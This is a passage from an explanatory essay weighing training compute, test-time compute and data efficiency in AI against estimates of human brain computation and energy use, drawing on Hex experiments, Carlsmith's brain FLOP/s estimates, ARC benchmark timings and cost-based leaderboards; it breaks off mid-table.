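Counting a system's need for data against it, but not its need for computation, is harder to justify if developers can substitute one for the other. A system that answers with little computation may have trained on millions of similar problems, and a system that learned from little data may have gone over it many times. How much this weakens the distinction depends on how much of one is needed to replace the other, and on where substitution stops working.

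### Training longer or thinking longer

*Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) reports an early measurement of how much training computation and test-time computation can replace each other in the game of Hex. In Hex, two players take turns placing tokens, and the first to connect their two sides of the board wins. Jones trained about 200 neural networks on boards from 3 by 3 to 9 by 9 cells using AlphaZero, a method in which a network learns by playing against itself and searches a tree of possible continuations before each move. Jones saved 2,800 snapshots at different stages of training and rated them by running about 700 million matches.

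During training, the programs searched 64 positions per move. After training, Jones varied the search from 1 to 512 positions on the largest board and found that ten times more training compute let a program play equally well with about a fifteenth of the test-time compute. If that rate holds for larger increases, a hundred times more training compute would cut the test-time compute needed by a factor of about 225 (15²). But a program can't search fewer than one position, and each network eventually stopped gaining much from more search.

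Jones had expected test-time compute to be much cheaper than training compute and was surprised that one could so easily replace the other. Jones thinks this is probably because a search only has to find a good move in one position, while training has to improve play in all of them.

The cheaper option depends on how often people use the model. If one model costs $100 million to train and 1 cent per question, and another costs $10 million to train and, at Jones's rate, 15 cents per question, the second is cheaper overall until people have asked about 640 million questions. A high test-time bill may therefore only mean that the developer expected few customers.

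Language models show a similar rate. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) compares leading models on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. To reach 70%, models trained with about 10²⁴ FLOPs needed 1.6 million tokens, and models trained with about 10²⁵ needed 111,300. The ratio is about 14, although the paper describes it as 1.4 orders of magnitude, which would be 25. The ratio in inference FLOPs is probably lower, because models with more training are usually larger and do more operations per token. The comparison also pools models from different developers and dates, so better methods may explain part of the apparent effect of training compute.

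*Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally can be More Effective* made a more controlled comparison in mathematics. *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally can be More Effective* (2024) compared a small model that could revise its answers or search among them with a model about 14 times larger that answered once. Both had the same total budget for training and use. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, and generating text takes about two. If the larger model has M times as many parameters, the small one can therefore multiply its computation per question by

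M + 3(M − 1)/R

where R is the number of tokens the model will generate in use, divided by the number in its training data. With M at 14, the three values of R in the study give very different allowances:

| Tokens generated in use, relative to training tokens (R) | Extra computation the small model can use per question |
|---|---|
| 0.16 | about 258 times |
| 0.79 | about 63 times |
| 22 | about 16 times |

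The small model generally did better on easy and medium questions or when R was low, while the larger model generally did better on the hardest questions or when R was high. The study concluded that the two kinds of computation cannot be exchanged one for one, and that extra computation at test time helped little on questions outside the small model's abilities. This is a problem for anyone who hopes to make a system general by adding test-time compute, since unfamiliar problems are often outside a model's abilities.

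Extra computation at test time can replace a much larger amount of training computation. *Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?* (2025) reports that small models with well-chosen test-time methods beat larger models on two sets of competition mathematics, while using 100 to 1,000 times less computation in total, including training. Ruiloba Portilla found that the rate of exchange varies with the task. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b took nine times as much computation to train as gpt-oss-20b, and it scored higher at every token budget. The larger model also gained five times as much from each additional token on SciCode, a test of scientific programming, but the smaller one gained more on tau2-bench, which tests the use of software tools.

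Reinforcement learning seems to replace test-time compute at a far worse rate. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord estimated from OpenAI's charts for o1 and o3 that raising a model's score on the AIME exam from about 20% to 80% takes either 100 times as much test-time compute or 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning. Ord thinks this fits with how little information reinforcement learning gives a model, which is less than a ten-thousandth as much per FLOP as training on text.

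Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replies that the estimate depends on slopes taken from a few data points, and that a better algorithm can more than double the slope. It also says that reinforcement learning lets models do tasks that they could not have done before with any amount of test-time compute. On such tasks, test-time compute cannot substitute for training, so a system that fails them is less capable, not just slower.

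### Learning more from the same text

In Jones's experiment, computation replaced human data entirely. The Hex programs started from random play and generated up to two billion training samples by playing themselves. This was possible because the rules of Hex define every legal move and determine who has won. Ordinary text has no such rules, so a model with little text has to learn more from the text it has.

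Planning for heavy test-time use can increase the need for data. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (Roberts, Cho and colleagues, 2026) looked for the best way to divide a fixed training budget between model size and training data when the developer also knows the test-time budget. The study used 106 small models and counted a question as solved if any sample was correct. On a set of simple reasoning questions, a model with 37 million parameters solved 57.9%. The best model trained by the usual rule of 20 tokens per parameter had 901 million parameters and solved 18.4%. The budgets imply that the small model had about 27 samples per question and the large one had only one. But the small model had also trained on about 115 billion tokens, and the large one on fewer than 5 billion. In this comparison, test-time compute made up for the model's smaller size, but the approach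 required 24 times as much training text.

Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, asked how much additional computation can improve a model when the amount of training text is fixed. They trained models on 200 million tokens of web text, with no limit on computation. They measured loss, which is lower when a model better predicts text it hasn't seen. Repeating the text or enlarging the model soon made the loss worse, because the model began to fit accidental details of its training text. Much stronger regularization, a penalty on large parameters, postponed this problem. Training several models separately and averaging their predictions helped further.

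They estimated that, with unlimited computation, the best combination of methods would match the standard method with 5.17 times less data. That figure is the limit of a fitted curve, not a measured result. They also continued training an existing model on mathematical text, where 4 billion tokens with the new methods beat 73 billion with the usual ones. This reduction in data is much larger, but the model had already learned a lot from earlier training.

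Baron, Berman and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling*, show how much depends on the method. On 100 million tokens, an earlier recipe reached its best loss, 3.35, at about 10¹⁹ FLOPs, and more computation made it worse. Baron and colleagues adjusted the training settings as the models grew and averaged several models. Their loss was 3.27 at the same budget and just under 3.20 with ten times as much computation. In their formula, the gain from averaging M models is

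largest possible gain × (1 − 1/M)^μ

where μ is a number fitted to the results. If μ is 1, two models give half of the possible gain and ten give 90%. So even a recipe that always benefits from more computation gets less and less for it, and averaging alone can't take the loss below a fixed limit.

Another approach is to have a model write additional text about the data. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2026), in *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs*, had a Llama model rephrase each document up to 32 times. Training on the original 200 million tokens and the rephrased versions gave the same loss as training on 1.48 times as much real text. The figure rose to 1.80 when Llama instead inserted explanations between the parts of each document. But Llama had already trained on much other text, so some of the improvement may have come from that text. Kim and colleagues argue that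 this doesn't fully explain the improvement, because other research has found that models can improve with text they write themselves.

In *Reasoning to Learn from Latent Thoughts*, Ruan, Band and colleagues (2025) start from the idea that written text leaves out most of the thinking behind it, and that a reader learns by reconstructing that thinking. They had GPT-4o-mini add the missing background and reasoning to passages of mathematical web text. A model with 1.1 billion parameters scored 25.4% on a set of competition problems when trained on the expanded text, compared with 5.7% when trained on the same amount of raw text. GPT-4o-mini is stronger than the model they trained, so its additions also brought in outside knowledge.

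In a second experiment, the small model got a little initial help, then wrote its own explanations, trained on them, and wrote better ones. It improved for at least three rounds, and improved more when it could choose among several candidate explanations. The same approach seems to work with more data. *Thinking Augmented Pre-training* (2025) found that added reasoning made training more data-efficient in runs of up to 100 billion tokens, especially for tasks that need reasoning.

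These results suggest that data inefficiency is partly a shortage of computation during learning, though the two faults remain distinct. In the 2025 estimate, unlimited computation without an outside model was equivalent to having about five times as much text. A Hex program, by contrast, could replace all of its human data with computation, because it could check whether it had won. Where no such check exists, computation has so far been a much poorer replacement for data.

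### Preparation that lowers the test-time bill

ARC puzzles come with a check, since a proposed rule must reproduce the example grids. *ARC-AGI-3* describes how a developer could exploit this. The developer uses a model to generate new puzzles in the same style and solve them, keeps the solutions that pass a reliable check, trains the model on the reasoning that led to them, and then repeats the process with the improved model. After millions of puzzles, most of the hidden test puzzles will resemble ones the model has trained on, so it will need little or no adaptation to solve them.

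GovAI, a research organisation, has a term for the computation in this process. GovAI's *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* calls it "inference-during-training", meaning that a developer has a model think at length in order to produce training data. The thinking still takes place, but long before the test, so no measure of cost per task includes it. Suppose that one system works out each puzzle from scratch, while another has prepared with synthetic ones:

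| Units of computation | Works out each puzzle | Has prepared |
|---|---|---|
| Before the test | 0 | 10,000,000 |
| Per puzzle | 1,000 | 1 |
| Test-time total for 100 puzzles | 100,000 | 100 |
| Overall total for 100 puzzles | 100,000 | 10,000,100 |

A penalty on test-time compute would make the prepared system look a thousand times better, although it used a hundred times more computation overall. After about 10,000 puzzles, it would have used less computation overall too. But if the testers switched to a different kind of puzzle, the first system might need no more computation per puzzle than before, while the prepared system would have to prepare again, so the penalty would favour the system with the narrower ability.

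Two ARC Prize entries come close to this contrast. NVARC, the 2025 winner, scored 24% on ARC-AGI-2 for 20 cents a puzzle after heavy training on synthetic examples. CompressARC, the small network that learns each puzzle from scratch, scored only 4%. NVARC is clearly better at these puzzles. But a measure of test-time compute counts all of CompressARC's learning and only the last part of NVARC's, so it can't show which is better at learning. Chollet's formula, which counts priors and experience, would also count NVARC's earlier training.

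*ARC-AGI-3* says that this kind of preparation, deliberate or not, has probably affected the leading models' results on ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2. Its evidence comes from ARC Prize's test of Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. The model receives the puzzles as grids of numbers, and the instructions mention neither ARC nor colours. Yet its reasoning included "Target is Green (3)" and "Pattern is Magenta (6)". These are the colours that ARC assigns to those numbers, so the model must have learned the colour code somewhere else.

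This is good evidence that ARC material was in the training data, but weak evidence that the model practised on millions of synthetic puzzles. The public puzzles and the code have been online since 2019, so a model could learn the colours from ordinary web pages. Knowing that 3 means green doesn't reveal the rule of a hidden puzzle. Chollet and colleagues report the same evidence and concede that they can't tell how much this familiarity raised the scores, or whether it was accidental.

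Training on similar problems makes low token counts harder to interpret. When Gemini 3 Pro solves a puzzle with 96 tokens of reasoning, it may have found the rule quickly, or it may have been trained on many similar puzzles. The same doubt applies when token use falls from one model to the next. Epoch AI notes that reaching about 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, took 43 million tokens with o4-mini in April 2025 and 5 million with GPT-5.2 that December. It names several causes of such reductions, including training small models to imitate the reasoning of larger ones. Some of the apparent gain in efficiency therefore comes from work that another model did earlier.

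A system can practise without becoming narrow, since people also become fast by practising. The test is whether the ability carries over to problems the practice didn't cover. *ARC-AGI-3* recommends that designers make hidden test problems different in kind from the public examples. This deals with preparation more directly than limiting test-time compute would.

### Words heard and words read

The complaint about data usually rests on a comparison with children. A child in a talkative household might hear 20,000 words a day, which is about 7 million a year and 100 million by age 14. Roberts and colleagues report that Google trained Gemma 2-9B, a fairly small model from 2024, on 8 trillion tokens. That is about 6 trillion words, or about 60,000 times as many as the child heard. Adding a few million words a year for a child who reads a lot would hardly change this.

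The experiments with scarce data offer a closer comparison, since their 200 million tokens are about 150 million words, or what this child would hear in 20 years. Kim and colleagues (2026) note that models at the scale they study can't reliably follow instructions, which a small child can do. Their models are also small, so lack of data isn't the only reason. But even the fivefold saving in data they estimated for unlimited computation would make up for very little of a gap of tens of thousands of times.

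Counting only words favours the child, who also sees and touches things, acts on them, and gets answers to questions. If all of this counts as data, the child's total is far larger and might exceed the model's. Sight can't explain the whole difference, though, because children born blind also learn to talk.

Some people also argue that evolution should count as human training, because a newborn's brain is the result of hundreds of millions of years in which animals that misjudged their surroundings tended to leave fewer descendants. A neural network starts with random parameters, so on this view, training on text has to provide what humans get from both evolution and childhood, and comparing it with childhood alone is unfair.

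The usual reply is that evolution can pass on very little information. The human genome has about 3 billion letters, with four possibilities for each, so it holds at most 6 billion bits, or 750 megabytes, and it has to describe the whole body. Gemma 2-9B takes up about 18 gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter. Our distant ancestors also never heard English. Evolution therefore can't have given children a store of sentences.

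But a small genetic inheritance can still be very valuable. A good way of learning might take few bits to write down but an enormous search to find, and evolution had time for that search. If so, people need little data partly because the search had already taken place, much as a system prepared in advance needs little computation during a test. Models also get some of this benefit indirectly, because they train on text written by people with evolved brains.

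In Chollet's terms, the dispute is about whether evolution counts as experience or as priors. If it counts as experience, every generation's slow learning is included, and humans look extremely inefficient. If it counts as priors, only what a newborn starts with matters, however long that took to evolve. The second choice better suits the question of how general a system is, which concerns what the system can do from where it starts. Chollet and colleagues take a similar approach with ARC, whose puzzles assume only notions that children typically acquire before age four.

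A defender of AI can ask for the same treatment and count a model's training as part of its priors. By that count, the model learns a new puzzle from two or three examples, as an adult does. But its priors must then include everything relevant in its parameters, which may include the results of practice on a million grid puzzles, something no newborn could have inherited.

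## How much computing a person does to solve one problem

Nobody has measured how much computing a person does to solve a problem, and comparing a model's test-time compute with a person's requires that figure. The EA Forum commenter who defended o3 relied on this gap. Researchers have tried to narrow it by estimating how many floating-point operations per second (FLOP/s) a computer would need to do what the brain does. Multiplying that rate by the time someone spends on a puzzle gives a total to compare with the model's.

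### A budget large enough to match the brain

Several later papers start from an estimate in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020). Joseph Carlsmith, a philosopher, wrote the report for Open Philanthropy, a grantmaking organisation that wanted to forecast when AI would match human abilities. He consulted more than 30 experts and tried four methods.

Carlsmith put most weight on the "mechanistic" method, which estimates the computation needed to model the brain's workings closely enough to perform the same tasks. Neurons send electrical pulses called spikes along fibres to junctions called synapses, where a spike can make the next neuron more or less likely to fire. Carlsmith reasons that events inside a cell affect a task only if they change the signals the cell sends, so a model that reproduces those signals can leave out most of the chemistry.

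His summary, *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes to Match the Human Brain* (2020), gives the numbers. The brain has roughly 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, and Carlsmith thinks the average neuron fires 0.1 to 1 times a second. Multiplying the low figures together and the high figures together gives

(10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses) × (0.1 to 1 spikes per second) = 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ spikes reaching synapses per second

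(10¹³ to 10¹⁵ spikes per second) × (1 to 100 FLOP per spike) = 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s

One FLOP per spike would cover a simple model of a spike's effect on the next neuron, and the allowance of 100 leaves room for complications. Carlsmith also counts the computation that determines whether each neuron fires. With about 10¹¹ neurons at 100 to 1,000,000 FLOP/s each, this comes to 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s again, so it doesn't change the overall range much. Learning, which alters synapses over time, adds significant uncertainty, but he thinks it plausibly fits within the same range. He expects the brain's other signalling mechanisms to add little, because they tend to be slower, rarer or less precise.

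The "functional" method starts from a part of the brain whose job a computer can already do. The image classifier EfficientNet-B2 uses about 10⁹ FLOP per picture, and people can recognise about ten pictures a second, so matching their speed takes 10¹⁰ FLOP/s. In his middle estimate, Carlsmith assumes that fully human performance would take 100 times as much, or 10¹² FLOP/s, and that the task occupies between a ten-thousandth and a thousandth of the brain. Scaling up to the whole brain gives 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ FLOP/s. He calls these assumptions "very made-up". Similar estimates from the retina run from 10¹² to 10²⁰ FLOP/s, depending on how much processing one thinks the retina does.

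The "limit" method uses Landauer's principle, a result in physics that sets a minimum energy for erasing one bit of information. Ordinary computer arithmetic erases bits, so an ideal computer running on the brain's 20 watts could perform at most about 7 × 10²¹ FLOP/s. Matching the brain could require more than this, because the brain may not compute by operations that resemble FLOPs, but several of the experts were confident that it requires far less.

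The fourth method infers the brain's computation from how fast it moves information. Carlsmith reports two such attempts but did not check them. One suggests 10¹⁴ FLOP/s or less, and the other suggests 10¹⁶ to 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s.

Carlsmith concluded that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is more likely than not enough to perform tasks as well as the brain, given the right software. He put the chance of needing more than 10²¹ FLOP/s at under 10%. He also warned that neuroscientists have no consensus on this, and that the experts who agreed to talk to him may have leaned towards low figures.

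These numbers estimate how much computing would be enough to do what the brain does. They don't count the brain's own operations, since the brain does no floating-point arithmetic. Carlsmith compares the problem to planning a brick bridge by studying a steel one. An engineer might conclude that 100,000 bricks would be enough, but the steel bridge contains no bricks, and a better design might need far fewer. Similarly, 10¹⁵ FLOP/s may be much more than the minimum. The figure also covers only arithmetic, and Carlsmith assumes that the computer has enough memory and can move data quickly enough to keep its processors busy.

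### Other estimates

Estimates from before Carlsmith's differ even more. In 2008, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom projected that emulating a brain would take 10¹⁸, 10²² or 10²⁵ FLOP/s, depending on the level of detail, according to AI Impacts' *Brain performance in FLOPS*. In 2018, Eric Drexler compared narrow AI systems with the parts of the brain that do similar work and arrived at less than 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. An emulation would likely need more because it copies the brain's processes, including any that make no difference to the task.

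Most of the recent papers stay close to Carlsmith. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) adopts his figure of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, while noting that any such figure is a translation because brains work very differently from computers. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026) uses 10¹⁶, with a range of 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁷, and attributes the spread to a question that has "no canonical answer". The economic model *GATE* (2025) starts from 10¹⁵ and raises it 10 to 100 times, arguing that the brain is highly efficient. It needs a figure for the computation AI would use to automate the hardest human tasks, and the software people actually write may well be less efficient than the software Carlsmith imagines.

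*High-performance neuromorphic computing architecture of brain* (2025) gives much higher estimates of 8.6 × 10¹⁶ to 1.7 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s by one method and 6.2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s by another. The first method counts 1,000 to 10,000 FLOP each time a neuron fires and uses a rate of 1,000 to 2,000 firings a second, the fastest that the recovery time after each spike permits. Real neurons fire far less often, so the first method's result is closer to the brain's maximum capacity than to the work it does on a puzzle.

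The firing rate might also raise Carlsmith's estimate. According to Quanta Magazine's *How Much Energy Does It Take To Think?* (2025), human neurons fire about 4 times a second on average, at least four times the rate he considered most plausible. But the same article reports that a signal arriving at a synapse triggers the release of chemical messengers only 20% of the time. That leaves about 0.8 successful transmissions a second, which is within his range. A simulation might still need some arithmetic to model the failures, so the two corrections may not cancel exactly.

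### From a rate to one puzzle

According to *ARC-AGI-3*, people take about 30 seconds on average to solve an ARC-AGI-1 puzzle. At 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, that is

30 × 10¹⁵ = 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP

Carlsmith's main range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s gives 3 × 10¹⁴ to 3 × 10¹⁸.

OpenAI has not disclosed the size of o3, so estimating how much computing it does also requires an assumption. The rule of about 2 FLOP per parameter for each token counts only active parameters, the ones the model uses for that token. Epoch AI's *How much energy does ChatGPT use?* (2025) assumes that GPT-4o has 100 billion active parameters, a deliberately high estimate. If o3 had the same number, it did about 2 × 10¹¹ FLOP per token. With the token counts given earlier, that comes to about 7 × 10¹⁶ FLOP per puzzle with six samples and 1.1 × 10¹⁹ with 1,024.

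On these assumptions, the six-sample setting used about twice as much computation as the person's 30-second budget, and the 1,024-sample setting used about 380 times as much. The smaller run did about 67 seconds' worth of a brain's work on each puzzle, and the larger run did about three hours' worth. A single sample used only a third of the person's budget. Generating the two or three novels' worth of text in the six-sample run may take no more computation than a person's brain uses when looking at the puzzle for a minute.

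The 30 seconds are about as uncertain as anything else in this calculation. A member of ARC Prize told Scientific American in *AI's Achilles Heel* that people solve these puzzles "within five seconds". Psychologists who timed people recorded much longer times. The largest study, *H-ARC* (LeGris, Vong and colleagues, 2024), gave 1,729 online workers five puzzles each. The average time per attempt was 4 minutes 19 seconds on the training puzzles and 6 minutes 39 seconds on the harder evaluation puzzles.

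Much of that time went into colouring squares with a mouse, which a model doesn't have to do, so LeGris and colleagues also estimated thinking time. For successful attempts, they added up the pauses of at least five seconds between actions, leaving out the time people spent writing down their solutions. This gave 1 minute 6 seconds for training puzzles and 1 minute 37 seconds for evaluation puzzles. The method misses any thinking people do while clicking, and it may count some daydreaming.

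Other researchers measured how long people look at a puzzle before they act. In *Fast and flexible* (2021), people took 36 seconds on average to make their first move and just over three minutes to finish. *Exploring Human Behavior During Abstract Rule Inference and Problem Solving* (Ahn, Do and colleagues, 2026) found an average of about 22 seconds before the first edit. Both delays are close to ARC Prize's 30 seconds, but they came from training puzzles, and people often keep working out the rule after they start drawing. Since o3 faced unpublished test puzzles, the longer thinking time on evaluation puzzles is probably a better guide.

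The table changes one assumption at a time. The last two columns give o3's computation as a multiple of the person's.

| Assumption changed | Person's budget (FLOP) | o3 with 6 samples | o3 with 1,024 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 × 10¹⁶ | 2.2 | 380 |
| Brain's rate is 10¹³ FLOP/s | 3 × 10¹⁴ | 220 | 38,000 |
| Brain's rate is 10¹⁷ FLOP/s | 3 × 10¹⁸ | 0.02 | 4 |
| Person takes 5 seconds | 5 × 10¹⁵ | 13 | 2,300 |
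| Person takes 97 seconds | 1 × 10¹⁷ | 0.7 | 120 |
| Person takes 6 minutes 39 seconds | 4 × 10¹⁷ | 0.2 | 29 |
| o3 has 25 billion active parameters | 3 × 10¹⁶ | 0.6 | 95 |
| o3 has 400 billion active parameters | 3 × 10¹⁶ | 9 | 1,500 |

With six samples, o3 might have used a fiftieth as much computing as a person or 200 times as much. Changing the person's time from ARC Prize's 30 seconds to LeGris and colleagues' 97 is enough to put the model below the person. With 1,024 samples, the model used more than the person in every row. Reversing that result takes a combination of assumptions. If the brain's rate is 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, the person takes 6 minutes 39 seconds and o3 has 25 billion active parameters, then even the larger run used only a fourteenth as much computing as the person. With all three assumptions at the opposite extreme, the same run used about 900,000 times as much as the person.

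The estimate for o3 also leaves out the computation used to refer back to earlier text, which is not included in the rule of 2 FLOP per parameter. This computation grows as a chain of reasoning gets longer, and each of o3's samples ran to tens of thousands of tokens. Including it would raise the estimate for o3, though probably by much less than the uncertainty in the estimate for the brain.

Toby Ord's comparison between o3's 43 million words and a ten-year-old's four minutes looks less extreme when both are measured in FLOP. At 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, the child's brain would do 2.4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP in four minutes, and o3's larger run used about 50 times that.

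### Which of the brain's work to count

These estimates count everything the brain does while a person solves the puzzle, including regulating heartbeat and body temperature and perhaps thinking about something else. An estimate of the computing used for the puzzle itself might count only the additional brain activity that the puzzle causes.

Energy measurements suggest that deliberate thought adds little to the brain's activity. In *The metabolic costs of cognition*, Jamadar, Behler and colleagues (2025) reviewed brain-imaging studies, including some that track glucose, the brain's main fuel. They report that deliberate, goal-directed thought raises the brain's glucose consumption by only about 5% above its resting level. The brain runs on about 17 watts by their figure, so thinking hard adds less than one watt. If computation rose in proportion to energy, solving a 30-second puzzle would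 take only about 1.5 × 10¹⁵ additional FLOP. The o3 preview would then have used 45 times as much with six samples and more than 7,000 times as much with 1,024.

Researchers disagree about whether mental effort uses extra energy. *An Integrated Perspective of Effort and Perception of Effort* describes one camp that thinks effort mainly redirects the brain's existing activity, and that cites studies in which blood glucose stays level during mental work. The review favors the opposing evidence. In animals, difficult tasks use up glucose in particular regions of the brain even when blood glucose doesn't change, and human brain scans show local increases in activity.

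Neither camp's evidence makes 5% a good measure of the work that goes into a puzzle, because 5% is a net figure. When a person starts a task, the brain regions involved become more active, and others, mostly those that are active during rest, become less active. Jamadar and colleagues describe this as an exchange that reverses when the task ends. Suppose the regions working on a puzzle increase their energy use by 15% of the brain's total, while other regions reduce theirs by 10% of the total. A scanner would record a net rise of 5%, though the added activity for the puzzle uses three times that much.

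The resting activity may be necessary for thinking. Jamadar and colleagues cite an analysis suggesting that ongoing background activity lets the brain respond quickly for little additional energy, and that a quieter brain would be slow to start on a task. If so, part of the other 95% goes to keeping the brain ready to think. A data centre is roughly similar, because it has to hold a model's parameters in memory before anyone sends the model a question. However, some of the brain's energy isn't used to process information. In grey matter, which contains most of the synapses, about 30% goes to maintaining cells and keeping them ready to fire.

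Excluding the computing a person doesn't notice would be even worse. People see at once that some squares form a cross or that a pattern is symmetrical. They aren't aware of working this out, but their visual system has to do it, and this may be a large part of solving an ARC puzzle. A language model that receives the grid as rows of numbers has to find the cross by other means, often by writing about it. If the comparison counted the model's tokens but left out the person's unconscious perception, it would count the work of finding the cross only for the model.

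A person's computing is harder to estimate for longer problems, because someone who gives up on a problem in the evening and sees the answer in the morning may have kept working on it unconsciously. A whole brain does 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP in twelve hours, about four times what o3 used on a puzzle at its high setting, and nobody can say what share of that went to the problem. This uncertainty hardly matters for a 30-second puzzle.

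A mathematician who spends 2,000 hours a year on one proof for seven years uses about 5 × 10²² FLOP at the central rate. That is more than 40 times what o3's larger run used on all 100 puzzles together, though the puzzles were much easier than the proof.

A person's total could also include the years of learning that prepared them for the puzzle. Twenty years at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s comes to 6 × 10²³ FLOP, close to the 10²⁴ FLOP that developers used to train the weaker group of models in Ruiloba Portilla's comparison. But counting those years would mean counting the model's training too. Test-time compute excludes training, so the fairest human equivalent is the computing a person does between seeing the puzzle and knowing the answer.

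### The electricity bill for thinking

Comparing energy instead seems to avoid the problem of translating brain activity into FLOPs. ARC Prize made such a comparison in September 2026, when it reported GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3. It had paid people to play the games in 90-minute sessions, and it noted that the fee mostly bought their time. To isolate the energy, it assumed that a brain runs on 20 watts and that electricity costs 20 cents per kilowatt-hour:

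0.020 kW × 1.5 hours = 0.030 kWh

0.030 kWh × $0.20 = $0.006

A whole session of thinking therefore costs 0.6 cents. People attempted about nine games in a session, which gives the 0.067 cents a game mentioned earlier. If only the additional 5% counts, the session costs about 0.03 cents. ARC Prize's report on o3 gave a looser estimate of "mere cents in energy" for a puzzle. At 20 watts, a 30-second puzzle costs about 0.003 cents.

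Brains run on food rather than electricity from the wall. The 0.030 kilowatt-hours equal about 26 kilocalories, the energy in a quarter of a banana, and that much banana costs more than 0.6 cents in most shops.

A bigger problem is that the human and AI figures cover different things. ARC Prize calls the brain's energy "a closer proxy to compare with AI" than the fee, but its figure for Astra's best run, about $19,000, is the price a customer pays. That price covers chips, buildings, staff and any profit as well as power, while the human figure covers only power. This makes the machine look worse than it would if the comparison used only electricity for both.

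Epoch AI's figures allow a rough version of that comparison for o3. They put the electricity for a 500-token answer from GPT-4o at about 0.3 watt-hours, on assumptions that lean towards high consumption. If o3 used the same energy per token, the results are:

| Solver | Energy per puzzle | Price at $0.20 per kWh |
|---|---|---|
| Person, 30 seconds | 0.17 watt-hours | 0.003 cents |
| o3, 6 samples | 200 watt-hours | 4 cents |
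| o3, 1,024 samples | 34,000 watt-hours | about $7 |

The smaller run used about 1,200 times as much energy as the person, although the two needed similar amounts of computation on the central assumptions. Most of the energy gap therefore comes from the hardware. At 10¹⁵ FLOP/s and 20 watts, a brain does the equivalent of 5 × 10¹³ FLOP per joule. Epoch AI calculates that an Nvidia H100 chip does about 10¹¹ FLOP per joule, because it consumes around a thousand watts and spends most of its time waiting for data.

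Computers use far more energy to move data than to do arithmetic. *Dendritic nonlinearities mitigate communication costs* gives an example in which adding two numbers takes about 20 femtojoules and fetching them from memory takes about 64,000 times as much. Jamadar and colleagues report a smaller gap in brains, where sending signals over long distances takes up to 35 times as much energy as computing locally. A brain also keeps its memories in the same tissue that does the processing, so it has less to fetch.

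On chips as efficient as a brain, o3 would have written the same tokens for about a five-hundredth of the energy.

### Whether not knowing the human figure helps either side

The EA Forum commenter's appeal to ignorance is fairly strong for the six-sample run, which produced most of o3's score. Plausible estimates of a person's computation fall both above and below the model's, so nobody knows whether o3 needed far more computation than a human to reach 75.7%. The appeal is weaker for the 1,024-sample run, which probably did use much more than a person would.

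Not knowing how much computation the brain does removes an objection to o3, but it gives no reason to think that people use a lot. Defenders who say that general intelligence may simply require heavy computation need the brain's true figure to be high, and Carlsmith found the arguments for a figure below his main range more persuasive than those for one above it.

Critics can also use the sufficient budget without knowing how much computing the brain does. If 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is enough to match a person, then some possible program could solve an ARC-AGI-1 puzzle with about 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP, which is 30 seconds at that rate. Compared with that program, o3's larger run wasted more than 99% of its computation. This is a fair complaint about o3's engineering, but if it counted against o3's generality, it might count against people's too. The minimum budget could be far below 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP, in which case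 the brain may also be wasteful.

The critics' strongest argument is that o3's computation might rise much faster than a person's as problems get harder. Testing this doesn't require knowing the brain's rate of computation. Hard thought changes the brain's energy use by only about 5%, so it is reasonable to treat that rate as roughly constant. A person who takes ten times as long on a hard puzzle as on an easy one then does ten times as much computation, whether the rate is 10¹³ or 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. The model's size also doesn't matter if the same model attempts both puzzles, so a critic only has to show that the number of tokens it uses rises by much more than a factor of ten.

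This test needs reliable human times, and the existing ones disagree. *ARC-AGI-3* gives 30 seconds for ARC-AGI-1 and 300 for ARC-AGI-2, a tenfold increase. But *ARC-AGI-2* reports a median of a little over two minutes per test grid on the newer benchmark, only about 40% more than the thinking time LeGris and colleagues measured on the older one. That median is also well under the 6 minutes 39 seconds they measured for a whole attempt, which would suggest that the harder puzzles took people less time. The studies used different participants and timing methods. A proper test would time the same people on both sets of puzzles and count the tokens a single model uses on each.

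## Benchmarks that report score against cost

Nobody can measure how much computing a person does, so benchmark designers who want to account for test-time compute mostly measure what a system costs to run. Some plot each system's score against its cost, some give every system the same budget, and some combine score and cost into a single number.

### Plotting score against cost

Reporting cost is useful even to readers who don't care about price, because extra attempts can be mistaken for a better method. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues showed this in *AI Agents That Matter* (2024) using HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems. Several published agents (AI systems that take actions such as running code) had scored well by debugging or "reflecting" on programs that failed the example tests. Kapoor and colleagues compared these agents with a simple baseline that reran GPT-4 after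 each failure, up to five times, with slightly more randomness each time. Even the best agent was not significantly more accurate than the baseline, and one agent cost over 50 times as much.

"AI Agents That Matter" recommends plotting accuracy against cost to find the Pareto frontier, the systems that no alternative beats on one measure without doing worse on the other. Mixtures of systems count as alternatives. If agent A scores 40% for $1 a task and agent B scores 60% for $3, tossing a coin to choose between them for each task scores 50% for $2 on average. An agent that scores 45% for $2 is therefore off the frontier.

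ARC Prize began reporting a cost with every score in March 2025, because it considered cost the measure most directly comparable between people and machines. The chart on its ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard page connects each model's results at different reasoning settings, so readers can see where more reasoning stops raising the score. The table uses ARC-AGI-1 results that Vahdati and colleagues collected in early 2026, and its last column divides the cost by the score.

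| System | Score | Cost per puzzle | Cost per correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 84.7% | $0.17 | $0.20 |
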